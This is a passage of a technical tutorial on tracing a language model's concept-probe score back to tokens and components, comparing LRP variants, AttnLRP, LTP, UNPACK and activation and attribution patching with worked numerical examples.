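A head's output at position i is the sum of aᵢⱼ M xⱼ over positions j. Token j affects this sum directly through xⱼ and indirectly through the weights, which depend on how well j's key matches i's query. Gradient × input counts both effects. Ali and colleagues showed that, if the match scores and inputs are centred, total relevance changes across the head by an amount that depends on the covariance between the scores and the inputs. Heads whose weights depend strongly on the content they carry can therefore get too much or too little relevance.

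One proposal is to freeze the attention weights. Each head is then a linear layer with weights aᵢⱼ, so all its relevance goes to the values at the positions it read from, and none goes to the queries and keys. The resulting attributions explain what the heads carried, given where they attended, but not why they attended there.

AttnLRP tries to include the reason. It treats each aᵢⱼ times its value as a product, so half the relevance goes to the value and half to the attention weight. The weight's half then passes back through the softmax. Write mᵢⱼ for the match score qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ. The rule is

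R(mᵢⱼ) = mᵢⱼ · (R(aᵢⱼ) − aᵢⱼ Σₖ R(aᵢₖ))

This is gradient × input applied to the softmax. The match score is a sum of products, so half of its relevance goes to the query at i and half to the key at j.

Consider a head at "platform" that sees only two tokens, "idiot" with a match score of 2 and "report" with a match score of 0. The softmax gives them weights of 0.881 and 0.119. Let the value be 1 at "idiot" and 0 at "report", and let the head's output have relevance 8. With frozen weights, the value at "idiot" gets all 8. Under AttnLRP it gets 4, and the attention weight on "idiot" gets the other 4. The softmax rule turns those 4 into

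2 · (4 − 0.881 · 4) ≈ 0.95

of which half goes to the key at "idiot" and half to the query at "platform". About 3 units of relevance have disappeared. Achtibat and colleagues assign them to a hidden bias, arguing that the softmax gives every token an equal positive weight even when all its inputs are zero, so its inputs can't be responsible for its whole output.

The argument is reasonable, but it treats a match score of zero as special, which isn't true for the softmax. Adding 10 to both match scores leaves the weights and the model's output unchanged. But the rule then assigns a relevance of about 5.7 to the match score of "idiot" and about −4.8 to that of "report", though the total is still 0.95. A shared offset like this arises whenever all the keys have a component in common, so some of the relevance that AttnLRP sends to the keys may reflect the offset rather than the individual words.

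Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with frozen attention by deleting tokens in order of relevance. If an attribution is good, the model's output should fall quickly when the most relevant tokens are deleted first and slowly when the least relevant are deleted first, so they measured the area between the two curves, where a larger area is better. In Llama 2-7B, the area was 2.50 for AttnLRP and 1.72 with frozen attention on film reviews, and 10.93 and 7.85 on predicting the next word in Wikipedia. They also counted how often the most relevant token fell inside the marked answer to a reading question. The rates for AttnLRP and frozen attention were 94% and 91% in Flan-T5-XL, and 96% and 50% in Mixtral 8x7B.

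They attribute the large gap in Mixtral to its gated MLPs and to the softmax that routes tokens to different expert blocks. The advantage of AttnLRP in such models may therefore come more from its rules for gates and routing than from its treatment of attention. On a grammar benchmark by Arras and colleagues, the better variant depended on the model family.

### One modified backward pass

Nobody has to program these rules layer by layer. Automatic differentiation software such as PyTorch has a "detach" command, which marks a number as a constant for the backward pass while leaving its value alone. Ali and colleagues used it to freeze attention weights and normalisation divisors. Arras and colleagues proved that the same trick reproduces every rule above, including those of AttnLRP. With square brackets around whatever is detached, the replacements are:

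| Operation | Replacement | Effect on relevance |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | x / [rms(x)] | Passes through a linear step |
| Activation function g | z · [g(z) / z] | All of it goes to z |
| Product of a and b | ½ab + [½ab] | Half goes to each factor |
| Attention, frozen weights | Σⱼ [aᵢⱼ] M xⱼ | All of it goes to the values |
| Softmax in AttnLRP | Unchanged | Some of it goes to the match scores |

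AttnLRP applies the product replacement twice within attention, to weights times values and to queries times keys.

None of the replacements alters a number in the forward pass. For the product, ½ab + [½ab] is still ab. Its gradient with respect to a is only ½b, however, and multiplying by a gives ½ab, which is half the relevance. After these changes, one runs the model, asks the software for the gradient of S, and multiplies it entry by entry by the embeddings:

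R = x ⊙ ∇̃S

where ∇̃ is the gradient of the modified network. Summing R over the entries of a token's embedding gives that token's attribution. The same pass also yields relevance for every activation along the way.

This version doesn't divide by zⱼ, so ε is unnecessary. Arras and colleagues also found it faster than LXT, the software released with AttnLRP, which at the time computed relevance explicitly at each layer. The modified gradient was 1.8 to 2 times as fast on BERT-base and about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses the same form to explain a forecasting model. Relevance patching (RelP) is a patching method that uses LRP's rules to estimate the effects of internal components.

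Applying the rules still requires finding the right places in each model's code. Lee and Millan Arias (2025) report in *Always Keep Your Promises* that LXT needed a custom copy of every supported model. Their alternative, DynamicLRP, attaches rules to elementary tensor operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. Automatic differentiation software already records these operations in a graph. With rules for 47 operations, DynamicLRP covered 31,440 of the 31,465 steps in the graphs of 15 models, including Llama, Gemma, a speech recogniser and Mamba, a language model without attention.

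The graph stores only the values needed to compute gradients. The gradient of a + b doesn't depend on a or b, so the software discards them, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance of the sum. When DynamicLRP reaches such a step, it postpones the division and creates what Lee and Millan Arias call a promise. It continues down the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recompute a and b, then divides the relevance.

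On an image transformer, DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP's faithfulness score of 1.46 and processed 9.7 images a second against 6.0, but used 1.6 GB of memory against 0.96 GB. A method can cover an operation without having a good rule for it. To get this result, Lee and Millan Arias chose settings that skip the softmax, and they had to set the strength of a rule that favours positive weights. They also describe a rule for addition that splits relevance in proportion to absolute size, which would give positive credit to an input that lowered a concept score. With contributions of 6 and −2 and a relevance of 8, this rule gives 6 and 2, where the linear rule gives 12 and −4.

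### Starting from a concept score

Most papers on LRP explain a logit, which is the dot product of the final activation with a column of the output matrix. A concept score has the same form, so only the starting point changes. At the probe's layer and position, entry i of the activation receives relevance

Rᵢ = vᵢ xᵢ

and these values add up to S = v · x. Relevance then passes down through the layers below the probe. The layers above play no part, and neither does the model's next word. In code, one calls the modified backward pass on v · x instead of on a logit.

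Achtibat and colleagues did something close to this for single neurons, where the direction has one nonzero entry. Neuron 3948 in the MLP block of layer 17 of Phi-1.5, a small language model, is most active on sentences about cold. The researchers collected the sentences that activated it most and used AttnLRP to trace its activation back to the tokens. In a sentence about January temperatures, this highlighted the references to coldness. They separately inspected the neuron's output weights and found that it promotes words such as "freezing" and "Arctic". A probe's direction usually has thousands of nonzero entries, but the backward pass takes no more computation.

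LRP distributes all of S over the tokens, including the part that any ordinary text would get. To avoid this, we can run LRP on both the moderator's note and the version with "artist" in place of "idiot", then subtract the attributions token by token. Because LRP conserves relevance, apart from what biases and the softmax absorb, each set of attributions adds up to its own score, and the differences add up to the difference between the scores. Unlike integrated gradients with the "artist" note as baseline, this method can give "harassment report" a nonzero value, because the words around it affect how much relevance it receives. But LRP freezes different attention weights and divisors in the two runs, so the difference for one word can combine a change in its own contribution with changes elsewhere in the network.

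*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a different method with a similar name, which starts at the model's output. In an image classifier, it passes relevance from a class such as "dog" down to a chosen layer, then sets the relevance there to zero in every channel except one, such as a channel that responds to fur. It passes the remaining relevance down to the pixels. The resulting map shows where the image contains fur that counted towards "dog".

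The distinction matters for the moderator's note. If the model goes on to write "removed" and the toxicity direction has no effect on that word, Concept Relevance Propagation has nothing to pass on. Starting from S still explains why the direction was active. To use the output-first method with a direction rather than a channel, one has to separate out the part of the activation that lies along v. For v of length one, the relevance that passes through the concept at one position is

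(v · x)(v · g)

where g is the modified gradient of the output with respect to x. This is S multiplied by the direction's effect on the output.

Below the chosen layer, LRP only scales and adds the relevance it starts with, so for a single position the two methods produce the same pattern over the tokens, up to a constant factor that may be negative. The patterns can differ when the concept is active at several positions, because Concept Relevance Propagation gives more weight to the positions where the concept affected the output more.

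Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues also follow relevance from one concept to the simpler ones beneath it. In an image of a bee-eater, a channel they describe as "animal on branch" drew on lower channels for horizontal pieces of wood and colourful feathers. The names are their own interpretations of example images. They choose these images by how relevant the channel was to a class rather than how active it was, because a strongly active channel may contribute little to the prediction. Choosing by activation is better for finding out what activated the channel.

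Soon afterwards, researchers were tracing concepts learned by language models to tokens. *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Joty and colleagues, 2023) presents HI-Concept, which trains a small network to find directions in a classifier's activations and rewards directions whose removal changes the prediction. On film reviews, removing one of these concepts from BERT's activations changed the small network's accuracy in recovering BERT's predictions by an average of 9.47 percentage points, compared with 0.06 for an earlier method.

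For BERT, the concepts were in the activation of a special token that summarises the text. Zhao and colleagues mapped them back to words with a technique by Chefer and colleagues that combines LRP, gradients and attention weights multiplied across layers. According to the AttnLRP paper, that technique approximates a mean squared relevance, so its scores are not shares of the concept score. HI-Concept is best seen as an early example of the task, and better tools now exist.

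### Relevance lost to position

A transformer needs to know the order of its tokens, and LRP usually ignores how it finds out. GPT-2 adds a learned vector Pᵢ for position i to the token's embedding Eᵢ. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that if an attribution counts only the embedding's share, whatever belongs to Pᵢ is lost and conservation fails. They repair this by making each input a pair of a token and its position. The linear rule then gives the position

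R(Pᵢ) = Pᵢ / (Pᵢ + Eᵢ) · R(Pᵢ + Eᵢ)

entry by entry.

Llama, Gemma and most other recent models use rotary encodings instead. These encodings rotate each query and key in every layer by angles that depend on its position, so the match score depends on the distance between two tokens. Bakish and colleagues treat each rotation as an additional input and give it half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key. This only works with a method like AttnLRP, because methods that freeze the attention weights assign no relevance to queries and keys.

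In Llama 2-7B, fine-tuned on film reviews, their version reduced the error in one perturbation test from 7.63 to 6.52 compared with AttnLRP. In Llama 3-8B, it reduced the error by about 8% on multiple-choice questions and 3% on next-word prediction. Attributions based only on positional relevance did surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions, with an error of 61.0, compared with 61.3 for the full method and 66.4 for AttnLRP. The results for images were mixed. When the most relevant patches were removed first, AttnLRP did better in half the comparisons.

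The case for the repair is clearest for learned position vectors. A rotary encoding is a fixed rotation, so LRP can treat it as a linear layer and pass relevance through without loss. The objection there is therefore about faithfulness rather than conservation. The repair also discards negative evidence, because Bakish and colleagues compute each token's score by adding up only the positive parts of its relevance. As a result, the scores no longer add up to the target.

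When tracing a concept, it seems better to keep the signs and report position separately. If "idiot" gets 5 for its meaning and 3 for its place in the sentence, the 3 may reflect how the model handles quotation, and adding it to the 5 would hide this.

### Disagreement with leave-one-out

You et al. raise the more basic objection that LRP violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function get the same attributions. Their example is the product of 2, 3 and 4, which is 24. When it is computed as (2·3)·4, LRP gives 12 to the factor 4 and 12 to the product 2·3, which splits into 6 and 6. When it is computed as 2·(3·4), LRP gives 12 to the factor 2 and 6 to each of the others. The function is the same in both cases, and setting any one factor to zero lowers the output by 24.

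This example has a simple answer. AttnLRP's derivation gives N factors equal shares, so treating the three numbers as one product gives each of them 8. But the software has to detect that the two multiplications form one product, and in a transformer other operations usually come between them. You et al. suggest treating larger parts of the attention block as a single unit, but they don't provide rules for doing so.

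They also tested whether the problem occurs in a trained network. They built two classifiers of handwritten digits with the same weights but a different order of multiplication in attention. The attention had no softmax, so the order did not affect the output. AttnLRP's attributions for the two classifiers had a correlation of only 0.79. The two sets of attributions had correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when a single input is removed. Integrated gradients gave identical attributions for both networks, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out scores, so implementation invariance is not enough to make attributions agree with the effect of removing inputs.

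Their tests on a real transformer concern the softmax. They fine-tuned BERT to classify short film reviews from SST and long ones from IMDB. They then compared AttnLRP with frozen attention by the correlation with leave-one-out and by the gap between the results of removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first. A larger gap is better.

| Method | SST, correlation | SST, gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, gap |
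|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Frozen attention | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On the short reviews, freezing attention more than doubled the correlation. Most of the improvement came from the middle and later layers, and You and colleagues found that AttnLRP's treatment could work better in early layers. They give two explanations for the softmax's errors. When all match scores are equal, attention is spread evenly by default, and LRP can assign relevance to tokens that did nothing to cause the even spread. When match scores are large but similar, changing one slightly has little effect but removing a token has a large effect, and the softmax rule accounts only for the effect of small changes.

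The evidence against AttnLRP is weaker than the SST correlations suggest. On IMDB the two variants have almost the same correlation, and on SST AttnLRP does slightly better in the removal test. Leave-one-out itself does worst on that test in both datasets, by a wide margin on IMDB. It is known to miss redundant words. If a text contains both "idiot" and "moron" and either is enough to raise the toxicity score fully, removing one changes nothing, so both get zero. It can also overcount, as in the product above, where three effects of 24 add up to three times the output. You et al. ran their transformer experiments only on BERT, so the results don't settle which variant to use for recent language models.

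It is useful to run a concept trace with both frozen attention and AttnLRP. Suppose "harassment" adds nothing to the toxicity score through its own content but leads a head at "platform" to attend to the quotation. Frozen attention assigns that head's relevance to the quotation and none to "harassment", while AttnLRP can pass some of it to "harassment" through the queries and keys. If the variants disagree about a word, deleting it and running one more forward pass shows how S changes without it.

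## Carrying the concept direction down layer by layer

The kind of backward pass that relevance propagation uses to give each token a number can also give a vector for every position at every layer. At the probe's layer, this vector is the concept direction v. One layer down, it is the direction that the blocks above turned into v on this text, and the process continues down to the embeddings. At each layer, the method first measures what each block contributed, then finds what that block responded to.

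### Direct contributions

The first step, as before, splits the concept score into direct contributions, which are the dot products of v with the embedding and with the output of each block below the probe. The split is exact if the probe reads the residual stream directly. If the probe reads the stream after normalisation, v must first be multiplied by the learned factors and divided by the frozen divisor.

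Some of the terms are usually negative. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) derived directions for 1,036 concepts from pairs of machine-written stories. For the concept of admitting an error rather than hiding it, "sorry" appeared in 39 of the 200 stories where the error is admitted and in none where it is hidden. In a layer-by-layer analysis, MLP blocks in the middle layers suppressed the directions of such telltale words more strongly than those of whole concepts. A middle block that lowers a toxicity score may therefore only be removing traces of wording.

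### What direct contributions miss

Reward models allow a direct test of this split. A reward model is a language model that rates answers with a single number, which developers use to train chatbots. The number is w · x + b, where x is the normalised final activation at the last token, so w takes the place of v. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) split the rewards of two such models, Skywork and ArmoRM, into direct contributions, then patched each block by replacing its output on the better of two answers with its output on the worse one, and measured the change in reward.

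In both models, the last MLP block was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 answer pairs on each quality tested. On the one helpfulness pair that Nadaf patched in Skywork, this block contributed 5.60 to the difference in reward, and the two MLP blocks below it contributed 1.90 and 0.91, but patching these late blocks had almost no effect. Patching the first two MLP blocks had the largest effects, 30.31 and 11.53, although their direct contributions were unremarkable. The rank correlation between direct contribution and patching effect, averaged over three pairs, was −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM.

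Nadaf's explanation is that parallel paths compensate for a missing late block. This can't explain the last MLP block, which has only the final normalisation and the reward head after it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out what happens when one replaces a component in that position. If r is the normalisation divisor before the replacement, r′ the divisor after it, and Δd the change in the component's direct contribution, an output y changes by

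Δy = (r/r′ − 1) y + (r/r′) Δd

Losing a large contribution should change the output unless the rescaling cancels the effect. A likelier explanation is that the patch missed the final token. The library copies activations only over the range of positions the two texts share, and the reward head reads only the final token. The library also omits the final normalisation when it computes direct contributions, so those are inexact too.

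The large effects in the early layers are easier to believe but less surprising. Replacing the first MLP block's output at many positions is almost like giving the model a different text. The patch's effect of 30.31 is also nearly five times the average reward difference between better and worse answers (6.4), so the patch may have pushed the model into a state that no normal text produces. Still, early blocks do act mainly through later ones, and direct contributions don't measure that.

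*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) reports a cleaner experiment on a first-layer attention head in a four-layer language model. In a sentence about something in a cupboard that ended "either on the top or on the", the head's direct contribution favoured "bottom" over "top" as the next word. It still did when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so the contribution did not depend on the cupboard sentence.

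Six heads in the third layer wrote a negative copy of the first head's output, which cancelled about 91% of it. They removed about 61% of its apparent contribution to the logits. Similar cancellation between the embeddings and a probe would produce a large positive term and a large negative one, and neither would mean much alone.

Ablation has the opposite weakness. A small effect doesn't prove that a component did nothing on the original run, because later parts of the model can compensate when it is ablated. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the outputs of single layers in a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. In most layers, the effects didn't match the direct contributions, and they were usually smaller. After the researchers replaced one attention layer's output, a later attention layer often contributed more. Rushing and Nanda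 found the same compensation for individual heads in several model families, although it was incomplete and varied from token to token. They estimate that perhaps 30% of it comes from the final normalisation alone.

A concept score allows a simple check on the code. If the probe reads the residual stream directly, no later block can compensate for a change to the last block before the probe. Replacing that block's output at the probe's position must therefore change S by exactly the change in the block's direct contribution.

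### From the concept direction to an effective target

The second step finds what each block responded to. For an attention head with frozen weights, this is the vector Mᵀv introduced earlier. Dunefsky and Cohan (2023), in *Observable Propagation*, applied this step repeatedly, starting from a difference between two logits, such as those of "she" and "he", and working down a chosen path. At each head they multiplied by the transposed matrix, and at each MLP block they took a gradient at a chosen activation. Vectors computed with and without normalisation had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, so normalisation hardly affected their direction. For paths made only of heads, the vectors depend only on the model's weights, so they describe what the heads can carry rather than what they carried in a given sentence.

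Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP) computes such vectors for a particular text, combines all paths, and includes queries, keys and gates. Its developers call the vector at each position the effective target, tᵢ. It starts as the target vector at one position and zero everywhere else. Because a residual connection passes its input on unchanged, moving down past a block keeps the old target and adds something to it:

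t below the block = t above the block + the directions the block responded to

In a gated MLP block, each neuron multiplies two numbers. Let x̃ be the normalised activation, s = w_G · x̃ the gate's input, u = w_U · x̃ the other factor (the up-projection), and w_D the direction in which the neuron writes. Its contribution to the target is SiLU(s) · u · (w_D · t). LTP makes this linear in two ways. The content path freezes the gate and gives

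g_up = SiLU(s) (w_D · t) w_U

The control path freezes u and treats SiLU(s) as s times a constant:

g_gate = (SiLU(s)/s) u (w_D · t) w_G

The dot product of either vector with x̃ is the neuron's whole contribution, so LTP adds half of each to the target.

Suppose the gate detects an insult with s = 2, the other factor detects quotation marks with u = 3, and w_D · t = 0.5. The neuron contributes 1.76 × 3 × 0.5 = 2.64. The target gains half of 0.88 w_U and half of 1.32 w_G, and each half accounts for 1.32 of the contribution. One layer down, the trace therefore follows both insults and quotation marks.

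For an attention head, the content path passes aᵢⱼ Mᵀtᵢ from position i to position j. The control paths start with how sensitive the target is to the match score between i and j:

δᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ (M xⱼ − Σₖ aᵢₖ M xₖ) · tᵢ

This sensitivity is positive if the content from j has a larger dot product with the target than the head's average output does. LTP passes these sensitivities back to the query at i and the key at j. The query receives them in the direction of the keys, and the key receives them in the direction of the queries. By default, the value path has a weight of ½, and the query and key paths have a weight of ¼ each. At the bottom, a token's attribution is the dot product of its embedding with its effective target.

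With the default weights, these rules are algebraically the same as AttnLRP's, and the effective target at each layer is the modified gradient ∇̃S. The objections to AttnLRP's softmax rule therefore apply to LTP too, and LTP's test results count as evidence about AttnLRP. LTP adds the option of changing the weights and the idea of examining the vector itself.

### What an intermediate layer shows

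At any layer, tᵢ · xᵢ is the part of the score that the trace assigns to position i. For the moderator's note, the score might be concentrated at "platform" near the probe, at the closing quotation mark some layers below, and at "idiot" near the embeddings. This would show where the information was at each layer, which token attributions alone do not.

The dot product of t with a block's output gives the block's contribution to S, including its effect through later blocks. At the probe's position, t still contains v, so this total includes the block's direct contribution. An early head that writes nothing along v can therefore still contribute to S through a later head that reads its output.

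One can also compare the effective target with other directions at the same layer, such as a sparse feature or a probe trained there. Dunefsky and Cohan propose a coupling coefficient for this:

C(y₁, y₂) = y₁ · y₂ / ‖y₁‖²

It estimates the dot product of an activation with y₂ when its dot product with y₁ is 1. The estimate is rough because it assumes that activations are evenly spread over all directions, which real activations are not.

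LTP's rules are linear in t, so if v is the sum of two vectors, one can trace each separately and the attributions will add up to those for v. This could be useful because concept directions overlap a great deal. In Qwen3-8B, Scherbakov and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.943 between their directions for warmth and empathy. Six shared directions accounted for about two thirds of the squared length of a typical concept vector, and the strongest seemed to separate good from bad in general. A trace of toxicity might therefore mostly show which words make the text unpleasant. Tracing the shared part and the remainder separately would show which words contribute to toxicity specifically.

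### A recursion that forgets the concept

*Every Component Is a Lookup* presents a similar recursion called UNPACK. It also starts from direct contributions, then divides each head's credit equally among its key, query and value branches, and repeats this until it reaches the embeddings. UNPACK can start at any component, and starting from a concept score would only require replacing the first vector.

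Unlike LTP, UNPACK uses the target direction only in the first step. Below that, it divides credit by how much each component contributed to the value vector or match score as a whole. Suppose a head reads both the toxicity of "idiot" and the fact that it is a noun, and only the toxicity affects S. UNPACK still credits the component that supplied the noun information. LTP mostly avoids this on its content path, because Mᵀt responds only to what matters for the target.

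In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a model reads a sentence such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" and should continue with "Alice". UNPACK also tested matched prompts with no repeated name as a control. It gave high credit to first-layer components on both sets of prompts. But in layers 2 to 6, the components that earlier patching experiments had linked to the task appeared among the contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the control prompts. The "artist" version of the note could serve as the same kind of control for a concept trace.

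### How LTP performed on token predictions

LTP's developers tested it on the logits of predicted tokens. They used Known 1000, a set of factual statements to complete, SQuAD v2.0, a reading test with short answers in the text, and 1,000 short film reviews from IMDb. In the disruption test, they masked the most relevant tokens first and measured the model's remaining confidence in its prediction, so lower is better. In the recovery test, they restored the most relevant tokens first, so higher is better. Both scores are areas under a curve, and the total is recovery minus disruption. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat:

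| Ranking method | Known 1000, disruption / recovery | SQuAD, disruption / recovery | IMDb, disruption / recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.2 / 20.6 | 23.7 / 25.0 | 59.0 / 57.8 |
| Average attention weights | 6.0 / 25.1 | 5.5 / 33.4 | 46.8 / 78.6 |
| Gradient × input | 11.3 / 20.3 | 14.7 / 17.2 | 69.4 / 50.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.6 / 25.3 | 9.9 / 26.1 | 52.3 / 68.2 |
| DePass, a forward decomposition | 7.6 / 26.3 | 12.6 / 27.5 | 68.2 / 56.1 |
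| LTP | 5.6 / 34.4 | 3.7 / 36.1 | 48.2 / 74.5 |

LTP had the best total on the first two datasets, but averaging attention weights beat it on the film reviews. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LTP led on all three datasets, and by a wide margin on the reviews. Across six models, it had the best total in 10 of 12 comparisons. The other exception was Known 1000 in Qwen3-4B, where DePass did better. The review sentiment task is the closest to tracing a concept, so the mixed result there matters most.

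They also ranked attention heads and MLP neurons, then zeroed or restored their outputs in that order. On Known 1000 in Llama-3.1-8B, LTP's total was 123.5, compared with 81.4 for attribution patching and 92.8 for ranking heads by activation size. On IOI, ranking by activation size scored higher than LTP, 92.9 to 86.9. In GPT-2 Large, attribution patching outperformed LTP on both tasks. A recovery score above 100 means that the partially restored network was more confident than the complete one, because the components that oppose the prediction were still missing. A higher total therefore does not always mean that a method better explains what the complete model did.

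LTP is faster than activation patching and DePass because it needs only one forward and one backward pass however many components it scores, while the computation required by the other two grows with the number of components. On Known 1000 in Llama-3.1-8B, LTP took 4.98 seconds and the other two took about 14.9 seconds each. On the longer SQuAD texts, LTP took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 for activation patching and 5,452 for DePass. Peak memory use was similar for all three methods.

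The developers also compared LTP's scores for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B with exact activation patching on 200 IOI prompts. The Pearson correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. Among the heads with a real effect, they agreed on the sign of every effect and had a rank correlation of 0.905. LTP therefore seems good at finding the important heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise.

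Much of the target is lost before it reaches the tokens. The softmax rule loses about 2.3% in each layer, and on 200 examples from Known 1000 the normalised gap between the tokens' total and the target was 0.73, compared with 1.01 for gradient × input. If the same proportion held for a concept score of 12, the attributions would add up to only about 3. One can still use them to compare tokens, but an attribution of 1 wouldn't mean that a token accounts for a twelfth of the score.

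The results depend considerably on the weights. On IMDb reviews in Llama-3.1-8B, the default weights gave a total of 38.3. Putting all the weight on attention's value path, which amounts to freezing attention, reduced the total to 28.4, and using only queries and keys reduced it to 6.8. This supports using AttnLRP's treatment of attention rather than freezing it, at least for sentiment in this model.

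Ranking components benefited more from weight on the control paths. On IOI, moving the MLP weights from an equal split to 90% on the gate raised the total from 87.7 to 153.4. An equal split is a reasonable default, but no single set of weights was best for ranking both tokens and components.

### Replacing the token with a concept

To trace a concept with LTP, one sets t to v at the probe's position and layer and to zero elsewhere, then runs the same recursion downwards. Starting below the top of the network leaves fewer layers in which the softmax rule can lose relevance. A known problem with using LTP to attribute a word's logit is that it misses how a component can make the word more probable by suppressing its competitors. A concept score avoids this problem because it has no competitors.

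LTP's tests do not validate this use, because they all evaluate explanations of token predictions. Training pushes a model to produce accurate logits but may not have shaped the direction found by a probe, so LTP's linear approximations could be less accurate for v. They ignore interactions between inputs that change together, and a concept such as quoted abuse may depend on those interactions.

A method can also do well on prediction tests without tracing its particular target. In a deletion test on GPT-2 small, *Every Component Is a Lookup* compared UNPACK with AttnLRP and with Information Flow Routes, which gives the same scores whichever token is being traced. Information Flow Routes scored 0.084, almost the same as UNPACK's 0.085 and higher than AttnLRP's 0.066. But it did worse than a random ranking on Known 1000 in LTP's tests, so some deletion tests are harder to pass without tracing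 the particular target. A proper test for concepts would delete the top-ranked tokens and measure S itself at a fixed position, then check that tracing an unrelated direction on the same text gives a different ranking.

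## Activation patching and its gradient approximation

Activation patching overwrites a single activation with its value from a different text and measures how S changes. It is the same kind of experiment as deleting a word and measuring S again, but it changes the inside of the network instead of the input. It needs no rule for dividing credit, because the model computes the result. But each activation needs its own run, so researchers who want to test thousands or millions usually estimate the results from a gradient.

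### Swapping one activation

The experiment starts from a pair of prompts, such as the moderator's note and the same note with "artist" in place of "idiot". They should have the same number of tokens, so that their positions line up. One runs the model on both and stores the activations. Then one runs the note again, and when the computation reaches a chosen component n, such as one attention head's output at "platform", one puts in the stored value from the "artist" note. The layers above respond as they normally would. The effect of the swap is

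Δ(n) = S(note, with n from the "artist" note) − S(note)

If S falls from 102 to 95, the effect is −7, so 7 points of the score depended on how "idiot" had changed that head's output.

This pair differs in only one word, so it can show which components carried that difference to the probe, but not which word mattered. Testing "harassment" requires a pair in which that word changes, for example to "weather".

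One can also swap in the other direction, copying an activation from the note into the "artist" run to see whether S rises. The two directions can give different results. Suppose two heads both carry the insult to the probe, and either is enough to raise S fully. Replacing one head's output in the note then leaves S unchanged because the other head is still intact, but copying one head's output into the "artist" run raises S by the full amount.

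When the metric is a concept score, each run can stop at the probe's layer, but the number of runs is still large. For a text of 15 tokens in Gemma-2-2B, with 22 layers below the probe, there are 2,640 combinations of head and position and about 3 million of MLP neuron and position. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, an earlier Google DeepMind model. Averaging over many pairs of prompts multiplies the number of runs by the number of pairs.

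### The first-order estimate

Let M(a) be the metric as a function of one component's activation a, with the input fixed and all later layers free to respond. Let a′ be the activation from the other run and δ = a′ − a the change. Activation patching measures

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

For a small change, this is roughly the slope multiplied by the step:

Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed this estimate and called it attribution patching. Two forward passes give a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass from M gives every gradient, so three passes are enough to estimate the effect of all 3 million neurons in the example above. The formula is gradient × input with the other run's activation as the baseline, applied to internal components as well as tokens.

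If M(a) = a² and a swap moves a from 1 to 3, the metric rises from 1 to 9, a change of 8. The slope at a = 1 is 2 and the step is 2, so the gradient estimate is 4. This is too low because the slope increases between 1 and 3. The second derivative of a² is 2, so the second-order term adds ½ · 2 · 2² = 4, which brings the total to 8. The total is exact because the higher derivatives of a² are all zero.

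Swapping in the opposite direction, from 3 to 1, changes M by −8, but the slope at 3 is 6, so the estimate is −12. The same pair of activations can therefore give an estimate that is too small or too large, depending on which run is used to compute the gradient.

The gradient estimate leaves out the second-order term, which grows with the square of the change in the activation. The estimate therefore tends to work better for small components than for the whole residual stream.

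### Where the slope misleads

Attention causes some of the worst errors. Suppose a head at "platform" attends to two tokens, with a match score of 8 for "idiot" and 0 for the other. The softmax gives "idiot" a weight of 0.9997, where the curve is almost flat, with a slope of about 0.0003. If swapping in the key from the "artist" note lowers the match score to −2, the weight falls to 0.119, a drop of 0.88, but the gradient predicts a drop of 0.003.

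A component can also affect the metric through two paths that nearly cancel. Suppose a head adds 10 to S directly and causes a later MLP block to subtract 9. Removing the head's contribution changes S by −10 + 9 = −1. If the gradient estimate of the block's response is 10% too large, the estimated change is −10 + 9.9 = −0.1, a tenth of the true size. Such cancellation occurs in the four-layer model that Janiak and colleagues studied.

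Even when neither happens, a change passes through every layer between the component and the metric, and the normalisation steps, softmaxes and gates in those layers make the metric's response nonlinear.

The choice of metric can also make the estimate useless. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out that some metrics have a gradient of exactly zero at the original run. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from their original values. It is zero before any change and can never be negative, so the original run is a minimum. The squared change in a concept score would have the same problem, but S itself does not.

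### The first tests and AtP\*

Syed and his co-authors applied the estimate to edges, the connections between pairs of components. In a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, they compared the estimates with measured effects and found a weak relationship (R² = 0.27). The fitted line had a slope of 0.531, which they took to mean the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. For one badly overestimated edge, they moved the activation gradually from one run's value to the other's. The effect rose steeply at first, then levelled off, so the initial slope exaggerated the full effect.

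Yet the estimates were good enough to pick out important edges. On two of three tasks, the edges with the largest estimates matched manually identified circuits more closely than the edges chosen by ACDC, an automated search that uses real activation patching. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the manually identified circuits are imperfect references.

The 2024 paper addressed attention and cancellation separately, in an improved method called AtP\*. When the swap changes a query or a key, AtP\* recomputes the softmax exactly and applies the gradient only to what comes after it:

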